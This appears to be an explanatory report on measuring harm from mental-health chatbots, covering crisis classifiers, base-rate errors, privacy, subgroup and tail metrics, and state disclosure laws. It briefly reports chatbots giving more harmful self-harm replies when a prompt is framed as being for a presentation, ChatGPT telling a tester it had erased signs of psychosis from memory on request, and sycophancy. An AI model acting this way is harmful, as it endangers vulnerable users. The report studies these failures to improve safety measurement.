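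A text classifier applies such definitions to far more conversations than clinicians could read. It usually scores each message or conversation, and the system flags those that score above a threshold the company chooses. Ash, the mental health chatbot that Stamatis and colleagues audited, uses two stages. The first converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the system can quickly recognise messages similar to known examples of risk. This stage flags messages broadly. In the second, a slower language model checks the flagged messages and discards false alarms.

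Any cut-off trades precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) against recall (the share of real cases that the system flags). A lower cut-off catches more real cases but also flags more false ones. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, but gives no figures for precision or recall.

The audit of Ash shows the compromise in practice. Stamatis and colleagues ran a language model four times on each conversation to look for signs of suicide or self-harm. In the September 2025 sample, clinicians reviewed every conversation that the model had flagged at least once and Ash's own classifier had missed. They confirmed a risk in 45 of 276, or 16%. The clinicians couldn't sustain that much review, so for December the researchers required three flags out of four. The clinicians then confirmed a risk in 35 of 68, or 51%. The stricter rule seems to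 have missed little, since none of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags turned out to be a case where Ash had failed to provide crisis resources.

Clinicians' judgments are the standard for testing a classifier, so their disagreements limit how well anyone can test it. In OpenAI's review of more than 1,800 replies, clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time. That is only about halfway between perfect agreement and the 50% expected if two people each called half of the replies bad at random. But these clinicians were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were acceptable, not whether the user was in crisis. In the Ash audit, where clinicians mainly had to decide whether a conversation showed a risk of suicide or self-harm, they agreed 97% of the time. Clinicians may find it easier to agree on whether someone is in crisis than on the right response.

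### Why most flags are false when cases are rare

Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms if the condition is rare enough. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a classifier has 99% sensitivity (another name for recall) and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves 99% of the other users unflagged. Among a million users, it would give these results:

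| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs | 693 | 7 | 700 |
| Everyone else | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |
| All users | 10,686 | 989,314 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 10,686 people, about 1.07% of users, but only 693 of them (6.5%) are real cases. If its specificity rose to 99.9%, 41% of the people it flagged would be real cases.

This can make the measured rate of harm in a subgroup far too low. Suppose people with real signs have a 1 in 100 chance of serious harm in a year and everyone else has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The flagged group would suffer about eight cases of harm, a rate of 7.4 per 10,000, while the true rate for people with signs is 100 per 10,000. The company would conclude that users in crisis were about seven times as likely as others to come to serious harm, when they were really 100 times as likely.

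A classifier's precision also changes with the population it screens. In a random sample of 600 Ash conversations, the researchers' model flagged all six that clinicians considered a risk, and wrongly flagged five of the other 594. Its specificity was 99.2%, and 55% of its flags were correct. But 1% of those conversations involved a real risk, as one might expect of a mental health chatbot. If only 0.15% of conversations on a general chatbot did, about 15% of the model's flags would be correct at the same error rates.

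Heavy users are also more likely to trigger false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless messages, someone who sends 25 messages a week has a 2.5% chance of at least one false flag that week, and someone who sends 300 has a 26% chance. A company that counted users with any flagged message would find signs of crisis concentrated among its heaviest users, even if they were no more troubled than anyone else.

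### Correcting the estimate

If the classifier's error rates are known, there is a standard correction. The flagged share is the sum of the real cases that the classifier catches and its false alarms:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the prevalence gives

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

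In the example, this is (0.010686 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.98 = 0.0007, or 0.07%, which is correct. But the calculation subtracts one number from another that is almost the same size, so a tiny error in the specificity has a huge effect. If the classifier still flags 1.0686% of users, the estimate depends on the assumed specificity like this:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 98.90% | −0.03% |
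| 98.95% | 0.02% |
| 99.00% | 0.07% |
| 99.05% | 0.12% |
| 99.10% | 0.17% |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in the false positive rate can shift the estimate from 0.02% to 0.07%, and an error of 0.1 points can produce a negative number of people. Sensitivity matters much less. If the company assumed that the classifier caught 80% of real cases instead of 99%, the estimate would rise only from 0.07% to 0.09%.

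Clinicians would have to read about 150,000 ordinary conversations to measure a specificity near 99% to within 0.05 percentage points. The 594 in the Ash audit leave a range of 98.1% to 99.7%, which is narrow enough for a check on Ash but too wide for estimating something as rare as 0.07%.

OpenAI doesn't explain whether its 0.07% figure is the share of users its system flagged or an estimate corrected for the system's errors. If it is the share flagged, the system can't have wrongly flagged more than 0.07% of users, so its specificity must be at least 99.93%. If it is a corrected estimate, its accuracy depends on how well OpenAI knows the system's error rates.

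It is usually better to have clinicians read a sample of the flagged cases. In the example, if they read 1,000 flagged cases and confirmed 65, the share of all users who were correctly flagged would be between about 0.05% and 0.09%, allowing for chance. The company would then have to look for missed cases among the users it hadn't flagged, which is harder. If it checked 600 of them and found none, up to 0.5% of unflagged users could still be missed cases, seven times the share it was trying to measure. To be fairly confident that it had caught at least half of the cases, it would have to check about 4,300 unflagged users and find none.

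### What detection misses

No classifier can identify people whose messages show no signs of crisis. Studies of recall also leave these people out, because the clinicians who label the conversations read the same text as the classifier. Stamatis and colleagues report that their model caught six out of six cases, but these were all conversations in which such signs were visible.

Indirect language also makes users in crisis harder to identify. In one of the three Ash conversations that received no crisis resources, the only possible sign of risk was "SH" near the end, which could have meant self-harm. Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute played a 13-year-old who asked about cutting herself, then claimed that the question was for a school project, and finally asked about sharpening knives for dinner, which is a harmless question by itself. Another tester described hearing voices and going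 three days without sleep, then told ChatGPT to forget it all because it was a joke. ChatGPT replied that it had removed those details from its memory, though it did advise talking to an adult.

The school project shows why messages presented as fiction or research are hard to handle. Novelists, nurses and students write about suicide without being suicidal, and flagging all of them would produce many false alarms. But if a system ignores anything that looks like research, a person in crisis can avoid being flagged by claiming to do research. When Stamatis and colleagues followed up prompts about self-harm with "This is for a presentation," the share of harmful replies from Ash rose from 0.4% to 10%.

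Systems that rely on accumulated signs may miss a person whose history is spread over several accounts or products, because each may show too little to raise a flag. The testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. The only four alerts in months of testing came from accounts with a long history of such conversations. The institute concludes that alerts depend more on history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI told the institute that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts hadn't been linked that long, but others had, so the delay explains only part of the result.

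Labels identifying users in crisis can also become outdated, and a company that never removed them would soon have a very misleading list. In the earlier example, where 1% of users are in crisis in any month and 12% at some point in a year, only one in 12 people on the list at the end of the year would be in crisis then. If labels expire too quickly, however, the company will miss people who are still at risk after they stop talking about it. One Ash user's conversation about self-harm included no crisis resources, which counts as a failure when conversations are assessed individually, but the user had received resources a week earlier and received them again three days later.

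### The privacy objection

To calculate a rate for suicidal users or minors, a company may have to keep a list of them. Such a list could do harm if hackers stole it, a court demanded it or the company sold it. At a precision of 6.5%, more than nine in ten people on the list wouldn't belong there.

A chatbot company's data on the users it flags could be sold. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction the platform on 1 December, along with chats from more than 21 million American accounts. Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) describes their claim that the data links each chat to a user's profile and includes risk scores for users the company had flagged. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only disclosed bidder was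 formed a day before the company chose it. The company may have assigned the risk scores to protect users, but a buyer could use them for something else.

Profiling could also make detection worse. Some people confide in chatbots because they fear other people will judge them. If they learn that a chatbot scores them, they may stop mentioning suicide, and the company will record fewer crises.

Researchers could arguably measure harm without a list of vulnerable users. They could take a random sample of conversations, remove the names, have clinicians read them and keep only the totals, much as Stamatis and colleagues did. But that study sampled only users who had agreed to share data for research, and they may have been more or less distressed than other users. The attorneys general also doubt that removing names is enough, since a long chat history can identify someone through details of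 their job, home and location. Researchers also can't tell from a sample of separate conversations how much of the harm falls on the same few people.

Donated chat histories let researchers follow individuals over time, and the donors know what they are sharing. Researchers can also study clinical cohorts whose patients agree to share their chats. Doctors have already established which of these patients have psychosis, so the study doesn't need a classifier to find them. Neither source represents all users, because donors have to be well enough to take part and clinical cohorts include only people who have seen a doctor.

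Record linkage could cover many more people. A company would replace each user's identity with a code and send a summary of their use to an independent body. Only that body would hold the key linking the codes to hospital and death records. Researchers would analyse the combined data without names, the company wouldn't learn who had been ill, and the hospitals wouldn't see any chats. OpenAI's age checks already separate information in a similar way. Persona sees the selfie or ID and deletes it within seven days, while OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Linkage would need legal authority or users' consent, and the independent body would have to avoid publishing figures for groups so small that a reader could recognise someone in them.

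These methods address the privacy objection better for research than for protection. Researchers can estimate how many users are suicidal without knowing their names, but a chatbot that offers help has to respond to a particular person. It can show a helpline number in reply to one message without keeping a record. To detect a decline over several weeks, however, a system has to store information from those weeks, and that record could be sold if the company goes bankrupt.

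## Whether percentile and subgroup metrics serve better than an average

A company that can roughly identify minors and users in crisis still has to decide which harm metrics to use. Suppose it has a million users, 1% of whom are vulnerable, and is choosing between two models. In a year, Model A would seriously harm 0.1% of ordinary users and 2% of vulnerable ones. Model B would seriously harm 0.05% of ordinary users and 5% of vulnerable ones.

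| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users harmed (of 990,000) | 990 | 495 |
| Vulnerable users harmed (of 10,000) | 200 | 500 |
| All users harmed | 1,190 | 995 |
| Average rate | 0.119% | 0.0995% |

Model B harms 195 fewer people than Model A, so its average harm rate is lower, but vulnerable users are two and a half times as likely to be harmed by Model B as by Model A. A company that looked only at the average would release Model B and report a 16% improvement.

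### Five alternatives to the average

A subgroup rate is the number of people harmed in a group divided by the number of people in that group. The worst-group rate is the highest of these, so a company that tracked minors, users in crisis and heavy users would report only the highest of the three rates. To lower that figure, the company would have to reduce harm in the worst-off group. Reducing harm in the other groups would not change it.

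Three other measures rank users by their risk instead of sorting them into named groups:

- The share of harm borne by the top 1% is the number of cases expected among the 1% of users at highest risk, divided by all cases.
- A percentile of risk is the level of risk that a given percentage of users don't exceed.
- The tail average is the mean risk among the worst-off fraction of users. In finance, where it is called conditional value at risk, it gives the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases.

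| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 0.119% | 0.0995% | B |
| Rate among vulnerable users (also the worst-group rate) | 2% | 5% | A |
| Share of harm borne by the top 1% by risk | 17% | 50% | A |
| 99th percentile of risk | 0.1% | 0.05% | B |
| 99.5th percentile of risk | 2% | 5% | A |
| Tail average, worst 1% | 2% | 5% | A |
| Tail average, worst 5% | 0.48% | 1.04% | A |

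The share of harm describes concentration well, but it is a bad target. A hypothetical Model C harms 2% of vulnerable users, like Model A, but only 0.01% of ordinary ones. It is at least as safe as Model A for everyone, and it harms 299 people instead of 1,190. Yet the share borne by the top 1% rises from 17% to 67%, because fewer ordinary users are harmed. A company could also lower the share by making its chatbot more dangerous for ordinary users.

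Comparisons based on percentiles can depend heavily on which percentile is chosen. Model B looks better at the 99th percentile and much worse at the 99.5th because the vulnerable group happens to be exactly 1% of users. A percentile also doesn't reflect how large the values above it are. If Model B harmed half of all vulnerable users, its 99th percentile would still be 0.05%.

The tail average includes everyone in the tail, so it changes gradually as the tail gets wider. Model A has the lower tail average for any tail up to 61% of users. Model B has the lower one for wider tails, including at 100%, where the tail average is the ordinary average. Of the measures that rank users, the tail average is the hardest to manipulate, provided the company knows each user's risk.

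### Percentiles of use and percentiles of harm

No company knows that. A company can see how much people use its chatbot, and perhaps who came to harm, and may be tempted to rank users by one of these instead.

Suppose vulnerable people are five times as common among the heaviest 1% of users as among all users, and that heavy use does not itself add to the risk. Of these 10,000 heavy users, 500 are vulnerable. Model B would harm about 30 of the 10,000, or 0.3%. The heaviest 1% of users would therefore suffer 3% of the harm, while the 1% most at risk would suffer 50%. If heavy use did add to the risk, the heaviest users' share would be higher, but a company can't assume that they are the same people as those most at risk.

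Ranking users by what happened to them fails less obviously. Each user either came to harm or didn't, and with either model more than 99.8% didn't, so the 99th percentile of harm is zero for both. The "worst-off" 1% would consist of everyone who came to harm plus thousands of people who didn't, which gives a tail average of 11.9% for Model A and 9.95% for Model B. These are the ordinary averages multiplied by 100, so Model B again has the lower rate.

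A useful tail average therefore requires predicting each user's risk before the harm occurs. The prediction can be rough. If only half of the 10,000 people a company ranked highest were vulnerable, the measured rates would be about 1.1% for Model A and 2.5% for Model B. Both rates would be too low, but they would still show which model is worse for the people at highest risk.

### The prevention paradox

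All of these measures face a serious objection. Under Model A, 990 of the 1,190 people harmed are ordinary users. Protecting every vulnerable user perfectly would prevent only 17% of the harm, while halving the risk to ordinary users would prevent 42%.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in the 1980s that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 and over had by far the highest risk, but only about 1% of births and 13% of the affected babies. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk and about half of the affected babies. *The pseudo-high-risk prevention strategy*, a later editorial, describes missing so many preventable cases as the fundamental failure of strategies that target high-risk people.

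As a result, a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it. Rose called this the "prevention paradox." If the company replaced Model A with Model B, each ordinary user's risk would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, a change nobody would notice, but 495 people would avoid harm.

Whether the objection applies to chatbots depends on how much riskier they are for vulnerable people. If a group makes up a fraction p of users and its members face r times the risk of everyone else, then

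group's share of harm = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

A group making up 1% of users suffers half the harm only when r, its risk relative to other users, reaches 99. Under Model A, r is 20, so the group suffers about a sixth of the harm. Under Model B, r is 100, so it suffers just over half. Nobody has measured r for serious harm from chatbots, so we don't know which model is closer to reality.

The objection also treats every case of harm as equally bad. Moving from Model A to Model B spares 495 ordinary users but harms an additional 300 vulnerable users. If a typical case among vulnerable users is more than 1.65 times as bad as one among ordinary users, the move does more harm than good. That threshold is easy to meet if vulnerable users attempt suicide while ordinary users lose sleep or quarrel with a partner.

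Even if all cases were equally bad, some people would reject Model B as unfair. It lowers each ordinary user's risk by 0.05 percentage points but raises each vulnerable user's by 3 points, sixty times as much. People who think small benefits to many can't justify a large burden on a few would choose Model A, while those who want as few people as possible to come to harm would choose Model B. No metric can settle that disagreement, but readers who see only the average can't tell that the choice involves this tradeoff.

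A company may not have to choose between the two models. If it could give Model A to vulnerable users and Model B to everyone else, 695 people would be harmed, far fewer than with either model alone. Rose likewise thought that protecting people at high risk was usually compatible with reducing everyone's risk.

### When the average is the right measure

The average is the right measure for anyone who needs to know the total harm. A health service deciding how many crisis counsellors to hire needs to know whether to expect 995 cases or 1,190, regardless of which users are affected. The same goes for a government weighing a chatbot's total harm against its total benefit.

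The average is also a sensible guide for people who don't know which group they are in. Many of the patients described earlier were in their first episode of psychosis, and some could hardly have known that they were vulnerable. For someone who doesn't know how vulnerable they are, the risk is 0.119% with Model A and 0.0995% with Model B, so Model B is slightly safer.

But the average depends on the mix of users. If vulnerable people made up more than about 1.6% of users instead of 1%, Model B would harm more people than Model A, even though neither model had changed. The overall effect of antidepressants depended on patients' ages in the same way. A company that relies on the average should therefore check how its mix of users is changing, and whether a modest shift would change the ranking of its models.

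### Precedents for measuring the tail

Researchers have already measured how concentrated exposure to false and extremist content is on social media. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed this research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. Around the 2016 American election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. On YouTube, 6.3% of users accounted for about 80% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020.

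The 1% of Twitter users most exposed to dubious links saw about 80 times the average number, while everyone else saw about a fifth of the average. Budak and colleagues recommend that platforms and researchers measure exposure at the extremes as well as for the typical user, so that the public can hold platforms accountable for that exposure.

These percentiles measure exposure rather than harm. Many of the heaviest consumers had sought the content out, and people who watched extremist channels tended to already hold hostile views about women and racial minorities. Ranking people by exposure therefore partly selects for those who already held such views. Similarly, the most absorbed chatbot users may include many who were unwell before they began using chatbots.

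*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied the tail average to language models. The researchers gave 11 models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three models, two of them among the 11 tested, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. To calculate each reply's risk, the researchers subtracted each score from 1, multiplied the four results and took the negative logarithm. Four scores of 0.1 give a risk of 0.42 and four of 0.8 give 6.4, so replies that are bad in several ways stand out. The tail average is the mean risk on the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of them.

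| Model | Average risk | Tail average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

In the test by Abhishek and colleagues, the average would have served almost as well as the tail measure. The two measures rank all 11 models in the same order, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places. Those two differ by only 8% in the tail, and the researchers warn that their data often can't separate models with neighbouring scores, so the swap may be due to chance. These main results don't support the paper's conclusion that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail.

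The tail average can still be useful. The two measures agree when a model that is bad on more prompts is also worse on its worst ones, as was usually the case in this test. They disagree in cases like Models A and B, where a change makes things better for most people but worse for a few. The test could not have found such a trade-off, however, because its tail consists of prompts, not users. The researchers also say that it doesn't estimate real-world rates of harm.

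A model's replies also vary when the prompt stays the same, because it chooses its words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most predictable reply to each request, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share rose from the same 1.6% to 64%, so testing one reply per request missed a difference between the two models.

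Generating 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues developed a shortcut. They altered each model's internal activity to make it produce harmful replies more often, collected those replies, and weighted each one by its probability under the normal model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a certain reply 10% of the time and the normal model gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a reply. With this method, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

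Small changes in wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. Phi-4, another of the models, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when asked one paraphrase of the question. A company that tests only one version of a question can therefore badly misjudge the risk when users phrase it differently.

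The method also works for sycophancy, which is closer to the failures described in reports of chatbot delusions. But the researchers tested only single replies, and they needed access to the models' internals. Their figures are probabilities of bad outputs and don't measure whether those outputs would reach a vulnerable person or injure anyone.

### Small groups and false alarms

Subgroup rates are less certain than averages because they are based on fewer people. By the rule of three, if nobody in a group of n users comes to harm, their risk could still be as high as about 3/n.

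For a million users with no cases, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 in a million. For 10,000 vulnerable users with no cases, the limit is 3 in 10,000. If 100 of those are under 15, the limit for them is 3 in 100, which is higher than the rate for vulnerable users under Model A. A company could truthfully report "no cases among young teenagers in crisis" when their risk was 3%.

This doesn't always make subgroup rates harder to use. To have an 80% chance of detecting that Model B lowers the average from 0.119% to 0.0995%, a company would need a trial with about 450,000 users on each model. For the same chance of detecting that Model B raises the rate among vulnerable users from 2% to 5%, the company would need only about 590 vulnerable users on each model, or about 59,000 users per model if it chose them at random. A trial could therefore be large enough to detect the increased harm to vulnerable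 users but too small to confirm the lower average.

Comparing many groups also makes it more likely that at least one will have a high rate by chance. Suppose a company divides 20,000 users into 20 equal groups, and every user's risk is 0.1%. The company should expect one case in each group, but there is about an 80% chance that at least one group will have three or more. Anyone relying on the worst-group rate would then conclude that this group faced at least three times the usual risk, but a different group would probably have the highest rate the next year.

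The usual remedy is to choose a few groups in advance, as researchers did when they examined antidepressants in young adults. The company can also require stronger evidence for each group when it tests many, but that makes it easier to miss a real danger. A short list of groups is therefore better than a long one with strict tests.

### How a company could flatter its figures

A company that chooses its own subgroups can choose ones that make its results look good. If the maker of Model B widens its definition of "vulnerable" to include 90,000 ordinary users who have mentioned feeling stressed, the group grows to 100,000 members with 545 cases. Its rate falls from 5% to about 0.5%, even though the same people come to harm.

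A company can also improve a group's rate by excluding some of its members. Suppose half of the vulnerable users face a risk of 8% with Model B and the other half 2%. If the company bans the first half, the group's rate falls from 5% to 2%, and 400 cases disappear from the company's records. Some of the banned users may be better off without the chatbot and others worse off, but the company's figures won't show which.

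Exclusion may still be the right decision, for instance if a chatbot is clearly unsafe for children. But an improvement in the rate isn't evidence that it was right. That evidence would have to come from finding out what happened to the people who left.

### What companies have to disclose

Companies voluntarily publish few percentile or subgroup figures. OpenAI's 2025 estimates gave the share of all weekly users who showed signs of distress, but no separate rates for minors or heavy users.

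From July 2027, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. They must also describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will post data from the reports online.

The reports may include "only" this information, so they will not give the number of users, their ages or what happened to them. A total of 500,000 referrals could mean that 500,000 people each received one, or that 5,000 people each received 100. A company that improved its detection would report more referrals and might look more dangerous, while one that detected nobody would report none.

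An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, according to a California Legislature analysis. The second figure would have counted possible bad responses, which the final law doesn't require. At one stage the bill also included regular third-party audits, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law omits them.

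California has since passed a stricter law for children. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. The law imposes time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. According to GovBuddy's summary of the bill, *SB 1119* (2026), operators must also assess the risks to children every year and submit to independent audits. The audit reports will be confidential, but the state's attorney general will publish an annual report on them from 2028.

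A draft of the bill on the CalMatters website required each assessment to summarise any evaluation results for each type of harm the bill covers. Auditors who see such results could check whether a model that improved on average became worse for minors. Whether the public learns of any such decline will depend on how much detail the attorney general includes.

The law may not produce a rate of harm for minors. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. The second option avoids intrusive age checks, but an operator that chooses it won't know how many of its users are minors, so it can't calculate that rate.

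Other states mostly regulate chatbots' behavior rather than the metrics companies track. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all 12 laws require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help, and that some require operators to publish it. None of the common requirements it lists involves reporting how many users come to harm. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require extra steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. To comply, a company will probably have to link each person's conversations, which would also let it count people instead of messages.

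More laws may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

### A minimal set of figures

A short annual report could meet most of the objections to any single metric:

| Figure | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Number of users, and how many had signs of distress, received a bad response or came to known harm, each counted separately | Shows the total, which subgroup rates leave out |
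| The same counts for minors, users in crisis and the heaviest 1% of users, with the size of each group | Shows whether a better average hides a worse rate for these users |
| A margin of error for every rate | Keeps "no cases" in a small group from passing as proof of safety |
| Share of cases outside all of these groups | Shows how much harm targeted protection would miss |
| Tail average for the 1% of users with the highest predicted risk | Includes people at high risk who belong to none of the groups |
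| Number of people banned or restricted in each group | Shows whether a rate fell because people were excluded |

A regulator should define the groups, and companies should keep the definitions fixed from year to year. If a definition has to change, the company can publish both versions for one year. An auditor would need to check the counts, including how many cases the company's detection system misses.

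For Model B, such a report would show 995 cases among a million users, a rate of 4.6% to 5.4% among vulnerable users, and about half of all cases outside that group. A reader could see that Model B was safer than Model A for most people but much more dangerous for a few. The company would have good reason to keep the improvement and fix the added danger before release.

Counts of known harm would be the report's weakest part, because companies rarely learn what happens to their users. Until someone links chatbot accounts to health records, the report would mostly describe signs of distress in users and bad responses from chatbots. Budak and colleagues suggest that social media companies let approved researchers examine sensitive data in a secure facility, as the US Census does. Chatbot companies could do the same, so that researchers could check the published figures without removing anyone's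 conversations from the facility.

Small companies would need a different arrangement. An app with 20,000 users might have 200 vulnerable ones, and even if there were no cases among them in a year, their risk could still be 1.5%. A regulator could pool figures from many such apps, as the FDA pooled small drug trials, but the result would describe the apps as a group and could hide an unusually dangerous one.
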